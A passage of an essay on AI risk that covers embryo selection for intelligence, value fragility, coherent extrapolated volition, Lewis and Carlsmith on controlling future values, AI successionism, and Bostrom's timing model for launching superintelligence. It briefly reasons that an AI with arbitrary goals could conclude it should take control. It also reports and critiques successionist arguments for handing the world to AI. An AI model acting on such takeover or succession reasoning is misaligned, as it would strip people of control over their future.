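Fertility clinics can already test embryos and implant the one with the highest polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated what this could do for intelligence. Their calculation amounts to:

expected gain = expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution × spread among siblings × accuracy of the predictor

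The first factor is how far the best of n embryos typically is above the average, which is 1.54 standard deviations for ten embryos. The spread is about 7.5 IQ points if genes account for half the variance in IQ and half of that genetic variance lies between siblings. Accuracy is the correlation between an embryo's predicted and actual genetic value.

With ten embryos and a perfect predictor, the gain is 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or about 11.5 points. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.3, the gain is about 3.5 points. Each extra embryo adds less than the one before, so a hundred embryos would raise the gain from a perfect predictor only to 18.8 points.

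Studies usually report the share of variance in test scores that a predictor explains. If half the variance is genetic, accuracy is the square root of twice that share. The share has to be measured within families, because a predictor tested on unrelated people also picks up the effects of family background, which is the same for all of one couple's embryos. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, studied 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins and found that predictions for cognitive traits were only about half as strong within families. The best predictors they cite explain 11% of the variance among unrelated people, a correlation of 0.33. If that also halved within families, it would be about 0.17.

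A sceptical analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, gives 4.9% for the current public IQ score and 14% as the most that any score of this type could explain within families. One company claims more for its commercial predictor, a within-family correlation of about 0.45 after correcting for the noise in short intelligence tests. It has kept its method secret, so outsiders cannot verify the figure. Put into the formula, these numbers give:

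| Predictor | Accuracy | Gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Half the best correlation cited by Lin and colleagues | 0.23 | 2.7 points |
| Public score (*Science fictions*) | 0.31 | 3.6 points |
| Ceiling for such scores (*Science fictions*) | 0.53 | 6.1 points |
| Company's own claim, corrected for test noise | 0.63 | 7.3 points |
| Perfect predictor | 1.00 | 11.5 points |

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated that selecting embryos would raise IQ by about 2.5 points. Predictors have improved since then, but the likely gain is still small. *Science fictions* points out that one person's score differs by 8 points on average between two tests a month apart. It also considers ten healthy embryos an optimistic assumption. The chosen embryo sometimes fails to implant, too. *PEStimate*, a 2026 model of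 screening for disease, found that earlier estimates of the benefit were too high because they ignored these failures.

### The search for much larger gains

Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought very large changes were possible if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could then select the best embryo, derive eggs and sperm from its cells, combine them into new embryos and select again. This process, called iterated embryo selection, would complete several generations of selection in a fraction of the time a child takes to grow up. Making the eggs and sperm is still the main technical obstacle.

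In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, the writer TsviBT wants many people to have intelligence seven standard deviations above the mean. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, so probably nobody ever has.

He compares several routes to enhancement. Editing genes in adult brains might raise intelligence by two or three standard deviations at best, because much of the brain's development is over by then. Linking distant parts of a brain through implants would probably take more than a million connections, and current devices provide fewer than ten thousand. Running a copied brain on a computer could produce a mind with distorted values, and even partial success might speed up AI development. He favours giving embryos many genetic variants associated with high IQ, by editing or repeated selection.

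By his estimate, existing predictors could add more than 50 IQ points this way. But he uses a predictor's accuracy in the general population, and if only half of the correlation holds within families, the gain falls to about 25. Both estimates are well short of seven standard deviations, which is 105 points. Better predictors or exceptional parents could close some of the gap, but nobody knows whether the effects of so many variants would keep adding up that far beyond the normal range. Scientists also can't yet reliably give such a cell the chemical marks on its DNA that an embryo needs to develop normally.

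### How long the plan would take

A child conceived now could join the research in about 25 years, around 2051. That child could have only the small gains in the table, because the stronger methods don't exist yet. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), TsviBT guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might produce them within five or ten years. The first strongly enhanced researchers would then start work between about 2056 and 2061. Another participant guessed that the technology would take about 50 years, because doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation grow up safely before going further.

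Forecasts for AI differ widely. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. On that timeline, the halt would have to last about 30 years before the enhanced researchers began work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey, the median expert forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Even then, it would arrive before the first strongly enhanced researchers were ready.

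Still, a median of 2050 leaves a good chance that AI arrives much later, and TsviBT thinks that possibility is reason enough to start now. Enhancing adults would shorten the wait, if anyone found a way to do it well enough.

A 30-year halt would also give unenhanced researchers 30 more years to work on alignment. Enhancement is essential to the plan only if they couldn't solve alignment however long they worked, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect. Someone who thinks the field mainly needs time could support the halt without the enhancement.

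### Whether smarter people would speed up AI instead

MIRI once doubted that enhancement would help. *New Paper*, MIRI's announcement of the Shulman and Bostrom preprint, said that iterated embryo selection might make humanity wiser, but might also speed up AI development more than it speeds up safety work, because AI development is easier for many people to do in parallel. Halting AI development first is supposed to remove that danger.

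TsviBT supports enhancement, but in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he set out the case against it. One of his points concerns theoretical work on new kinds of AI, which brilliant people would speed up most. Governments can find large training runs because these need huge data centres, but theoretical work needs only ideas and ordinary computers. Enhanced researchers could therefore weaken a halt that depends on monitoring computing power.

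His main answers are in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones, just as surgery needs more knowledge than cutting someone. He adds that smarter researchers might see the danger for themselves, and that their warnings would be harder to dismiss. He also applies Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would reduce the risk, and it would be a coincidence if the current level of intelligence were the safest.

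The reversal test is weaker here than when applied to a few more years of healthy life, because the change would be so large. TsviBT himself notes that the present level of intelligence might be safest because laws and institutions have adapted to people of roughly that ability. There is also some evidence against the hope that more intelligent people would recognize the danger. One participant in the discussion estimated that millions of people have an IQ above 145, and observed that almost none of them work on the risks of AI.

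Enhanced people might also become more capable without becoming wiser. TsviBT compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not the self-control. He replies that judgement and wisdom are partly cognitive skills, so intelligence should help with them. Intelligence probably helps somewhat, but the predictors are built from test scores and schooling, which measure wisdom badly if at all.

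### Eugenics, consent and access

Critics say that choosing embryos for intelligence revives eugenic practice even when parents choose freely. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, warns of false expectations, parents treating children as objects, and stigma attached to traits. He wants policymakers to consider prohibiting the practice, with possible exceptions later for serious late-onset diseases. Professional societies have warned that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use, according to the 2026 review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*.

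Habermas's objection is especially strong here, because a child conceived to save the world from AI would grow up under an unusually demanding plan. TsviBT concedes that a baby can't consent, and replies that its parents could also select for health and sanity. That would make the child's life better, but the plan would still be someone else's. The proposal avoids most of this problem if parents choose for their own reasons and the children choose their own careers, but then nobody can promise that enough of them will work on alignment.

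Yudkowsky and Soares would weigh these harms against the death of everyone. That comparison is compelling to those who share their forecast, but somewhat less so while a halt is working, because the danger is no longer immediate. They would presumably answer that no halt lasts forever.

TsviBT argues that enhancement would be dangerous if only a small group had it, because that group could escape everyone else's control. If it were widely available, he argues, the majority would also become better at restraining people who misuse it. He therefore wants general access once the expensive early stages are over. But the plan relies on the first enhanced people, who would be born during those stages, probably to wealthy parents with an unusual faith in technology. Many existing predictors also work less well for people without European ancestry, so even free treatment would not benefit everyone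 equally.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that people who reject human enhancement can still join them in shutting down frontier AI development, and argue afterwards about whether to ban enhancement or subsidise it.

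## How human value is defined, and who may decide the values of the future

If researchers, enhanced or not, learn how to give a superintelligence any goal they like, they will still have to choose one. Yudkowsky has long argued that humanity could lose nearly everything if that choice were even slightly wrong. If he is right, it matters a great deal what human values are and who gets to speak for them.

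### The claim that value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in reliable detail. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose lives he could never understand, but he thinks one would come about only if someone who valued such things worked to create it. Most possible minds, such as a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, would not do that work.

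Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one thing people care about and keeps the rest. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that cared about feelings, but not about whether they were true, would feel that it had helped a friend when it had helped no one. A mind that put no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, although he admits he doesn't know whether this is possible.

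Yudkowsky argues that our dislike of repetition is a quirk of human evolution, so a superintelligence might not find endless repetition pointless. Any agent has a reason to explore until it knows which option is best, but most would then keep choosing it forever.

Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, objects that more intelligence should help an agent improve its ethics, and asks how people can depend on their values if those values are so fragile. He considers goals not centred on human beings, such as spreading life and culture or maximising the number of free minds. But he finds that seemingly benevolent goals may still pose significant risks, which is roughly what Yudkowsky would predict.

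The philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites a better objection from the researcher Katja Grace, who points out that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of being slightly wrong. A more general argument starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Among ordinary options, a slightly wrong goal and the right one mostly favour the same things. A very powerful optimiser searches far beyond those options, where the two goals may favour different things. The option that scores highest on the wrong goal might then be no better by the right goal than one picked at random. Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight.

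Much depends on how different goods combine. Suppose a machine has 90 units of resources to divide among joy, novelty and contact with reality, but its makers forget to include novelty. The machine then gives 45 units to each of the other two.

| How the goods combine | Value with all three | Value with novelty forgotten | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value equals the scarcest good | 30 | 0 | 100% |
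| Total value is the sum of the goods' square roots | 16.4 | 13.4 | 18% |

In the second row, each good adds value by itself, and each extra unit of it adds less. Yudkowsky accepts that not every omission would be fatal, so he needs the first row to be right for only a few goods. Someone who thinks a universe of endlessly repeated bliss would still be fairly good holds a view closer to the second row.

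Adding a stray goal is also much less dangerous than leaving one out. The LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* gives the reason. Let U be a complete and correct measure of value, and let W be any other goal whose score lies between 0 and 1. A machine that maximises U + W chooses some outcome x, while y is the best outcome by U alone. Since the machine preferred x:

U(x) + W(x) ≥ U(y) + W(y), and therefore U(x) ≥ U(y) − 1

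If one unit of U is a trivial amount, the machine's world is almost as good as the best one. According to the post, values are fragile when someone tries to define them but fairly robust after that. A reader commented that things nobody is trying to maximise can still be produced in quantity, as carbon dioxide is in the modern economy. A machine whose makers forgot to include novelty in its values might therefore produce some as a by-product, though nobody could count on it.

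### Humanism without an upper limit

Two years before "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky (2007) gave a much simpler account of the good in "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism". He argued that transhumanism is ordinary humanism applied consistently. If life is good and death is bad, they stay so at every age, and he saw no reason to refuse a lifespan of a million years. In the essay, republished by Fri Tanke as *Transhumanism som förenklad humanism*, he asked whether it would be good for doctors to restore a sickly 120-year-old woman to full vigour, and insisted that this was not a trick question. He thought bioethicists who say that life is good only up to some critical age had added a special case that morality doesn't need.

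The two essays are compatible up to a point. The earlier one is advice for people who already have the rest of human morality, and its list of goods includes beauty, fun, laughter, challenge and learning. A machine whose only goal was to maximise life and health might deprive people of these other goods by confining them to bed for safety.

Yet Yudkowsky treats simplicity very differently in the two essays. In 2007 he thought a moral rule was better for having no special cases, while in 2009 he warned that a goal missing one detail could ruin the universe. Someone who believes that a good life needs an ending could say that mortality is one of the details he left out. He would presumably answer that such people have accepted death only because they couldn't avoid it, and would change their minds if they understood more. To support that answer, he would need a way to find out what people would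 want if they understood more.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

He had proposed one in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004). It starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and wants to help gives him box B, because Fred would have asked for it if he had known what the friend knows. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to extend this kind of help to everyone:

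1. The machine works out what each living person wants.
2. It predicts what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.
3. It looks for wishes on which these idealised people agree.
4. It acts on those wishes. Where the idealised people disagree, it leaves things alone.

Agreement is a matter of degree, and a wish carries less weight if the machine cannot predict it confidently or if it conflicts with the person's other wishes. Yudkowsky also thought that making the machine act should require more agreement than stopping it. He hoped that the procedure would keep programmers from imposing their own morality, allow moral progress, and give nobody a motive to fight over who writes the code.

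Özkural thinks human preferences contradict each other too wildly for this procedure to work. He also wonders whether it would lead to voyages to other stars or just more luxury homes and sports cars. The procedure allows for present disagreement because it compares what people would want after reflection, but nobody has shown that people would agree much more by then.

Three people might respond differently to a treatment that stops ageing. Miriam accepts death because she believes that God set a limit to human life. Leo wants to live for ever. Ana has not decided, but good evidence that the treatment is safe would persuade her to take it. The machine has to predict what each would want if they knew more, which depends on what they would learn.

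| What "knowing more" includes | Miriam | Leo | Ana | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical facts only | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Disagreement |
| Religious facts as well, if there is no God | Probably accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Agreement to use it |
| Religious facts as well, if God wants people to die | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Agreement to do without it |
| How a thousand years of life would feel | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

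If the machine counts only medical facts, the outcome depends on whether Miriam objects to other people taking the treatment. If she refuses it only for herself, all three can agree that people should be free to take it. If she thinks it wrong for anyone, the machine does nothing and Leo dies of old age, so he would not see its inaction as neutral.

Two parts of the procedure also conflict in Miriam's case. She wishes she were more devout, so becoming more the person she wishes to be would strengthen her faith, but knowing more might destroy it. The machine needs a rule about which comes first.

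Yudkowsky answered that people's idealised wishes should also determine how the idealising is done. But the machine needs a first version of the idealised Miriam before it can consult her, and the programmers must write the rules that produce that version. A devout first version and a sceptical one might each endorse the rules that created her. The programmers could therefore have great influence over the outcome even if they wanted none.

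### Lewis on power over later generations

C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, worried about people in this position in 1943. In the last chapter of *The Abolition of Man*, he argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is always power that some people have over others. His examples were the aeroplane, the radio and the contraceptive. A government can use aeroplanes to bomb people and radio to deceive them, and contraception lets people alive now decide who will exist later.

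One generation can also hold this power over the next. The better it becomes at shaping its descendants, the less they can do except carry out its plans. If one generation learns to give its descendants whatever values it likes, everyone born afterwards has to live with its choice, however wonderful their machines are. Only a few people in that generation would make the choice, so the conquest of nature would end in "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

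Lewis called these few the conditioners. Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, but he thought they were bound by the morality they taught. He believed that all cultures recognise roughly the same objective moral law, which he called the Tao. A Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country passes on to his son a standard that binds them both. If the father thinks this false but useful, he is shaping his son for a purpose the son doesn't know about, as a poultry-keeper does with a chick. The conditioners would treat all morality this way. Because they would be deciding what people should feel is right or wrong, they could not rely on their own sense of right and wrong to make that decision, and Lewis expected them to fall back on whatever they happened to desire.

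Lewis's argument about power doesn't depend on the Tao, and it applies to Yudkowsky's proposal. Carlsmith finds the programmers in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" noticeably like Lewis's conditioners. He adds that even if a worldwide democratic process settled the values of the future, the participants would be a tiny fraction of the people who had to live with the result. The fear that a few people will set everyone's values also appears in recent papal warnings about AI.

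### Carlsmith on the drive to control the future

Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) is about how agents with different values should treat one another. He wrote it while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He now has a small part in the work that Lewis feared, having since joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model Claude.

In a lecture on the series, Carlsmith traced much of the thinking about AI risk to an attitude he calls deep atheism. Deep atheists think that nature is indifferent to us and, in line with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence does not make a mind good. They also distrust competition, since a competitor who sacrifices something good for more power is more likely to win. If nothing else can be relied on to produce a good future, the obvious conclusion is to take control oneself. An AI system with some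 arbitrary goal could reach the same conclusion.

The same reasoning applies to other people. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in a machine that supplied convincing illusions. By Yudkowsky's standard, their values would ruin the future. Utilitarians who want to maximize happiness and those who want to minimize suffering agree on most everyday questions, but with unlimited power the first group might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that each person can trust only their present self, because the next book they read might change them slightly.

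This is a serious dilemma for Yudkowsky. If small differences in values are disastrous, other people are dangerous in much the same way as machines, and his procedure will find little agreement to act on. If they aren't, an AI system with roughly human values might be good enough. He could avoid the dilemma by claiming that people would come to agree on reflection and AI systems would not. People do have similar brains and similar childhoods, but Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown this to be enough. Carlsmith guesses that a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. He would also prefer that we not judge one another by how we would rule the universe.

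Deep atheism could justify frightening behaviour, but Carlsmith does not reject it for that reason. He argues that Lewis comes close to the mistake of rejecting a view because of its consequences, since the claim that life without the Tao would be tyranny is no evidence that the Tao exists. Lewis also offers no advice on what to do if it doesn't exist. By Lewis's standard, even a loving father who teaches his son to share is a "poultry-keeper", because a small child has no settled values of his own for the father to respect.

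Carlsmith argues, against Lewis, that people can shape the values of the future without tyranny. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about paperclips. Someone diverts it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is glad to exist. Diverting the boulder is different from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain. Bob is also no less free because someone foresaw his choices. He can think for as long as he likes and act on what he cares about, so he is as free as anyone whose character came from genes and upbringing. Refusing to choose would only leave the matter to other people or to mindless nature, which also produced smallpox.

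This seems right about Bob's freedom, but Lewis was also complaining about the person at the button. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. Each copy would be as free as Bob, but the dictator would still be a tyrant, because he left no room for anyone unlike himself and nobody had given him the right to decide. Habermas had a similar complaint about parents who design a child.

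Carlsmith therefore proposes limits. People who work on alignment sometimes say they are creating Bob instead of Alice, but he doubts that current training fits this description. Developers repeatedly adjust a model's internal connections until it behaves as they want. If at some stage it has values of its own and does not want them changed, further training starts to resemble brainwashing. He thinks it matters whether the one being influenced consents, understands what is happening and can refuse. He also thinks the method matters. He would happily let someone try to change his mind with a thought experiment, but not by rewiring his brain.

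Carlsmith allows exceptions for self-defence. If the only way to stop a Nazi from shooting five children were a dart that would permanently make him kind, Carlsmith would fire it. He would not fire it at a law-abiding woman who stacks boxes of paperclips in her own backyard, though her values are just as far from his. By this reasoning, developers may change an AI system's values to stop it from killing people, but that does not entitle them to turn it into an ideal servant once everyone is safe.

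He wants humanity to put off irreversible choices until it is much wiser and has a fair and legitimate way of deciding. He also wants people to learn to enjoy what they don't control. But he uses the story of Timothy Treadwell, an activist who approached grizzly bears very gently until one ate him, to warn against taking this too far.

These limits are attractive, but they resemble the rules that human neighbours of roughly equal strength live by. Carlsmith argues that such rules also help agents to cooperate, which gives even a selfish agent a reason to keep them. That reason weakens as one party grows strong enough to ignore the others. His limits could restrain people who already accept them, but would not stop a dictator or a superintelligence that did not accept them.

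### The successor view

Some writers think it is a mistake to want human values to govern the future at all. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a definition of AI successionists by the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel. She says they believe that AI systems could become morally better than people, so it would be wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values, and that people should hand over the world even if humanity goes extinct as a result.

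The roboticist Hans Moravec gave this view its family imagery in *Mind Children* (1988), where he regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring because people would build them and teach them what they know. Parents expect their children to take over, and in *Robot* (1999) he wrote that people should give these machines every advantage and bow out when they had nothing more to contribute. But parents do not usually expect their children to displace everyone else's living children, as these machines would.

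Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward, argues that AI will inevitably succeed humanity. He reasons that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people should prepare for this and can choose to regard the machines as their offspring. Each step in his reasoning is plausible, though the claim about power is the weakest, since the most intelligent people do not generally hold the most power. Even if every step is correct, the argument shows only that AI will replace humanity, and this is no more a reason to welcome replacement than the inevitability of old age has been a reason to welcome aging.

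Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, wants humanity to create a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. His main concept is potentia, Spinoza's term for the powers by which living things persist and act. He hopes the successor would keep expanding those powers far beyond what humans can do, and he wants it to be conscious. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes Faggella's position as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro no longer agrees with this position, but he still finds the arguments compelling because nothing in science requires humans to always be superior to machines.

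That is true, but superior ability does not give anyone a right to take another's place. Faggella's condition also raises the control problem again. A machine that merely looked conscious could inherit the universe and leave it with nobody to enjoy it, as in Yudkowsky's third example. To avoid this, people would have to decide which qualities make a successor worthy, find a way to test for them, and prevent anyone from building an unworthy one. This is a version of the alignment problem with a different target, which somebody would have to choose.

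In August 2014, Elon Musk wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer, hands control to the main system, and then has nothing left to do. On 5 October 2026 Musk took a different tone, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many readers took this to mean that machines should replace people, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus called it terrifying. Musk did not say that people should disappear.

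### Hanson's case against controlling descendants

The economist Robin Hanson argues that we should not try to control the values of our descendants, including artificial ones. He points out that human values have changed enormously, mostly because of competition, accident and new technology rather than careful moral reasoning. He expects this to continue with or without AI, so distant human descendants would probably have values we would dislike. He thinks people who accept this about their human descendants but demand control over artificial ones are simply favouring their own kind. We are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values, and he thinks we should likewise not fix the values of those who come after us. He also expects AI systems to think much as people do, because companies will design them to do jobs that people now do.

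Our being glad proves little, because almost anyone is glad to have their own values. Creatures who loved suffering would be glad that we had not prevented them. A better test, as *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* points out, is whether the Greeks would approve after full reflection. If Aristotle would have come to see that slavery is wrong, then its abolition was progress by his own standards, and he would have been mistaken to prevent it. But Hanson thinks that kind of reasoned change is rare. If the Greeks would still have been horrified after full reflection, his comparison suggests that our descendants will horrify us too, which sounds more like a reason to control them than a reason not to.

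Hanson is still right that fear of AI often includes a more general fear of the future. People who object only to machines with strange values should explain why they don't mind human descendants with strange values. One good explanation is that later generations of humans have mostly waited for earlier ones to die, while a superintelligence might not. That justifies preventing AI systems from killing or overpowering people, but it does not justify permanently fixing the AI systems' tastes.

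### Humanist replies

In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published after his death in 2003, the philosopher Bernard Williams answered the charge that humans are wrong to favour their own kind. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. Williams would ask a human who accepted their reasoning and helped them whose side he was on. He argued that people may care especially about one another without thinking themselves important to the universe. In his view, the universe has no point of view from which anything is important, so humans who value human life are not going against a better judgment of what matters.

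Successionists reply that a racist could say the same about his race. Williams thought the cases were different because a racist usually has to invent reasons, such as false claims about other people's abilities, while "it's a human being" needs no such support. That may not satisfy someone who is sure that an AI system feels more deeply than any person. Loyalty to humanity also doesn't excuse mistreating such a system. But Williams's argument is strong enough to justify refusing to die out for the system's sake, which is a much smaller demand than permission to mistreat it.

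Another reply concerns consent. Torres quotes an old remark by Sam Altman that if he were not involved in building AI, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Most people are not involved. Parents make way for their children willingly, but a few researchers who handed the world to an AI successor would be giving up something that belonged to everyone.

Torres thinks that criticizing only successionists excuses too many others. Many transhumanists reject succession by separate machines but still want posthumans to replace the biological species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) gives the example of the investor Peter Thiel. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for a long time. He eventually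 said it should, then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

The present human species might come to an end whether people transform themselves or hand the world over to successors, and Torres is right that the word "successionism" can hide this. But the two futures differ in who has to agree. People can each consent to their own transformation, and those who refuse can stay as they are, at least if the transformed leave them enough land, work and political power to live on. Handing over the whole world would affect everyone, so it can't be done only for those who agree to it.

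## Weighing longer lives against the risk of extinction

People who want the same future can still disagree about how much danger to accept to reach it sooner. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that the acceptable level of danger depends on whose welfare counts.

He began with the case for developing technology quickly. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, then for every second of delay in settling them, more than ten trillion possible human lives would never be lived. On an impersonal view this is an enormous loss, so it might seem that people should go as fast as they can.

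Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled supercluster stayed equally good for a billion years, settling it 10 million years late would lose 1% of the total value. Raising the risk that nobody ever settles it by one percentage point would cause the same expected loss. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. People's choices can realistically delay technology only by years or decades, so an impersonal utilitarian should almost ignore speed and concentrate on reducing existential risk.

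In the same paper, he reached a different conclusion for the person-affecting view. Extinction would shorten the life of each person then alive by about 40 years, a loss he thought terrible but comparable to world poverty or disease. Those people might also gain enormously from advanced technology, but only if it arrived before they died. They would therefore have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. He published a detailed calculation of that balance 23 years later.

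### The surgery analogy and the launch condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive now. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody does. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people intended might cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery tomorrow but has only months to live without it. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because declining to build a superintelligence would not keep people safe.

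His simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Let m be the yearly risk of death and q the quality of life, with 0 for life before the launch and 1 for life after it. If the yearly risk never changes, people live for another 1/m years on average, so life without superintelligence is worth q₀/m₀. A launch that kills everyone with probability p is worth (1 − p) × q₁/m₁. Launching is the better bet if:

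(1 − p) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀, and therefore p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. He assumes 1,400 years after a successful launch, the average if people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If life is no better than before, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. These limits rise to 98.6% and 66.7% if life after the launch is twice as good.

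The 97% risk is only the point at which average life expectancy breaks even. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than 40, but hardly anyone would accept a 97% chance of dying this afternoon for it. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would even toss a coin between death and twice their remaining life. The calculation also leaves out the option of launching later.

### How long to wait

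A heart patient might put off surgery until surgeons have a safer method. Delay could likewise give researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but more people would die before the launch. Suppose that life is equally good before and after, and that the risk p falls exponentially at rate k. A year of waiting then has these effects:

- It lowers the risk by about k × p, and a successful launch is worth 1/m₁ years.
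- People live through the year itself, which is worth one year.
- A proportion m₀ of people die, and each loses an expected (1 − p)/m₁ years.

The best moment to launch comes when the benefits of waiting no longer exceed the cost:

k × p/m₁ + 1 = m₀ × (1 − p)/m₁, and therefore p = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

With 40 years before the launch, 1,400 after it and k at 10% a year, p is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes ln(0.50/0.194)/0.10, or about 9.5 years, to fall that far. The same assumptions give these results for other dates:

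| Launch | Risk of extinction at launch | Present people still alive | Average years left, counted from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| After 9.5 years | 19% | 79% | 899 |
| After 39 years | 1% | 38% | 546 |
| Never | None from AI | None eventually | 40 |

By this reckoning, it is better to take a 50% risk of killing everyone today than to wait until the risk is only 1%, because most people alive now would die during the wait. The impersonal view favors waiting. Reducing the risk from 19% to 1% takes about 30 more years, while "Astronomical Waste" would justify a delay of 180 million years for that reduction, or 10 million years per percentage point.

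Bostrom gives the same formula in an appendix, but he gets 9.4 years because he treats 10% a year as a fall from 100 to 90 over a full year, a continuous rate of 10.5%. One entry in his table of waiting times looks like a mistake. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80%, but the formula gives 31.4 years. Correcting this doesn't change the general pattern.

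Waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk enough. When a 50% risk falls by half every year, the best wait is 3.9 years, since most of the risk is soon gone. When it falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because the deaths during a delay outweigh the added safety. If the risk starts at 99%, close to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and also falls by 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of 35.5 years, and the launch still has a 69% chance of killing everyone.

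The formula sets the level of risk at which to launch, not the date. This answers one reader's worry that each generation would apply the formula afresh and postpone the launch again. If people 9.5 years from now also have 40 years left on average, they will launch, because the risk will have reached 19%.

### Discounting, priority for the worst off and a late pause

Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is. If they discount the future at 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years to them now, and 40 years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching therefore falls from 97% to about 44%.

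Discounting also tends to lengthen the wait. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 11.3 years with discounting, compared with 9.4 without it. The wait drops to 6.7 years if life after the launch is twice as good. It rises to 8.4 if people also value each extra year of a long life a little less than the one before.

Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. His results for a 3% rate, which he calls medium, do not fit this conclusion well. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. With a starting risk of 80%, the wait is 76 years, by which time most of the people whose interests he counts would be dead.

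Many people think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain, and many of them can't wait for better odds. He rejects the view that a life is complete after about 70 years, which would change the conclusion because the young would then have the most to lose.

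His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. In his models, the best pause at that stage often lasts a few months to a few years. Safety tests help because developers can launch sooner if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

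He is more wary of a general halt. Work might move to secret military projects or to the least cooperative countries. Computing power might also build up during the halt and allow a sudden, dangerous leap when it ended. A strictly enforced worldwide ban could prevent some of this, but he fears that it might become permanent or lead towards global totalitarian rule.

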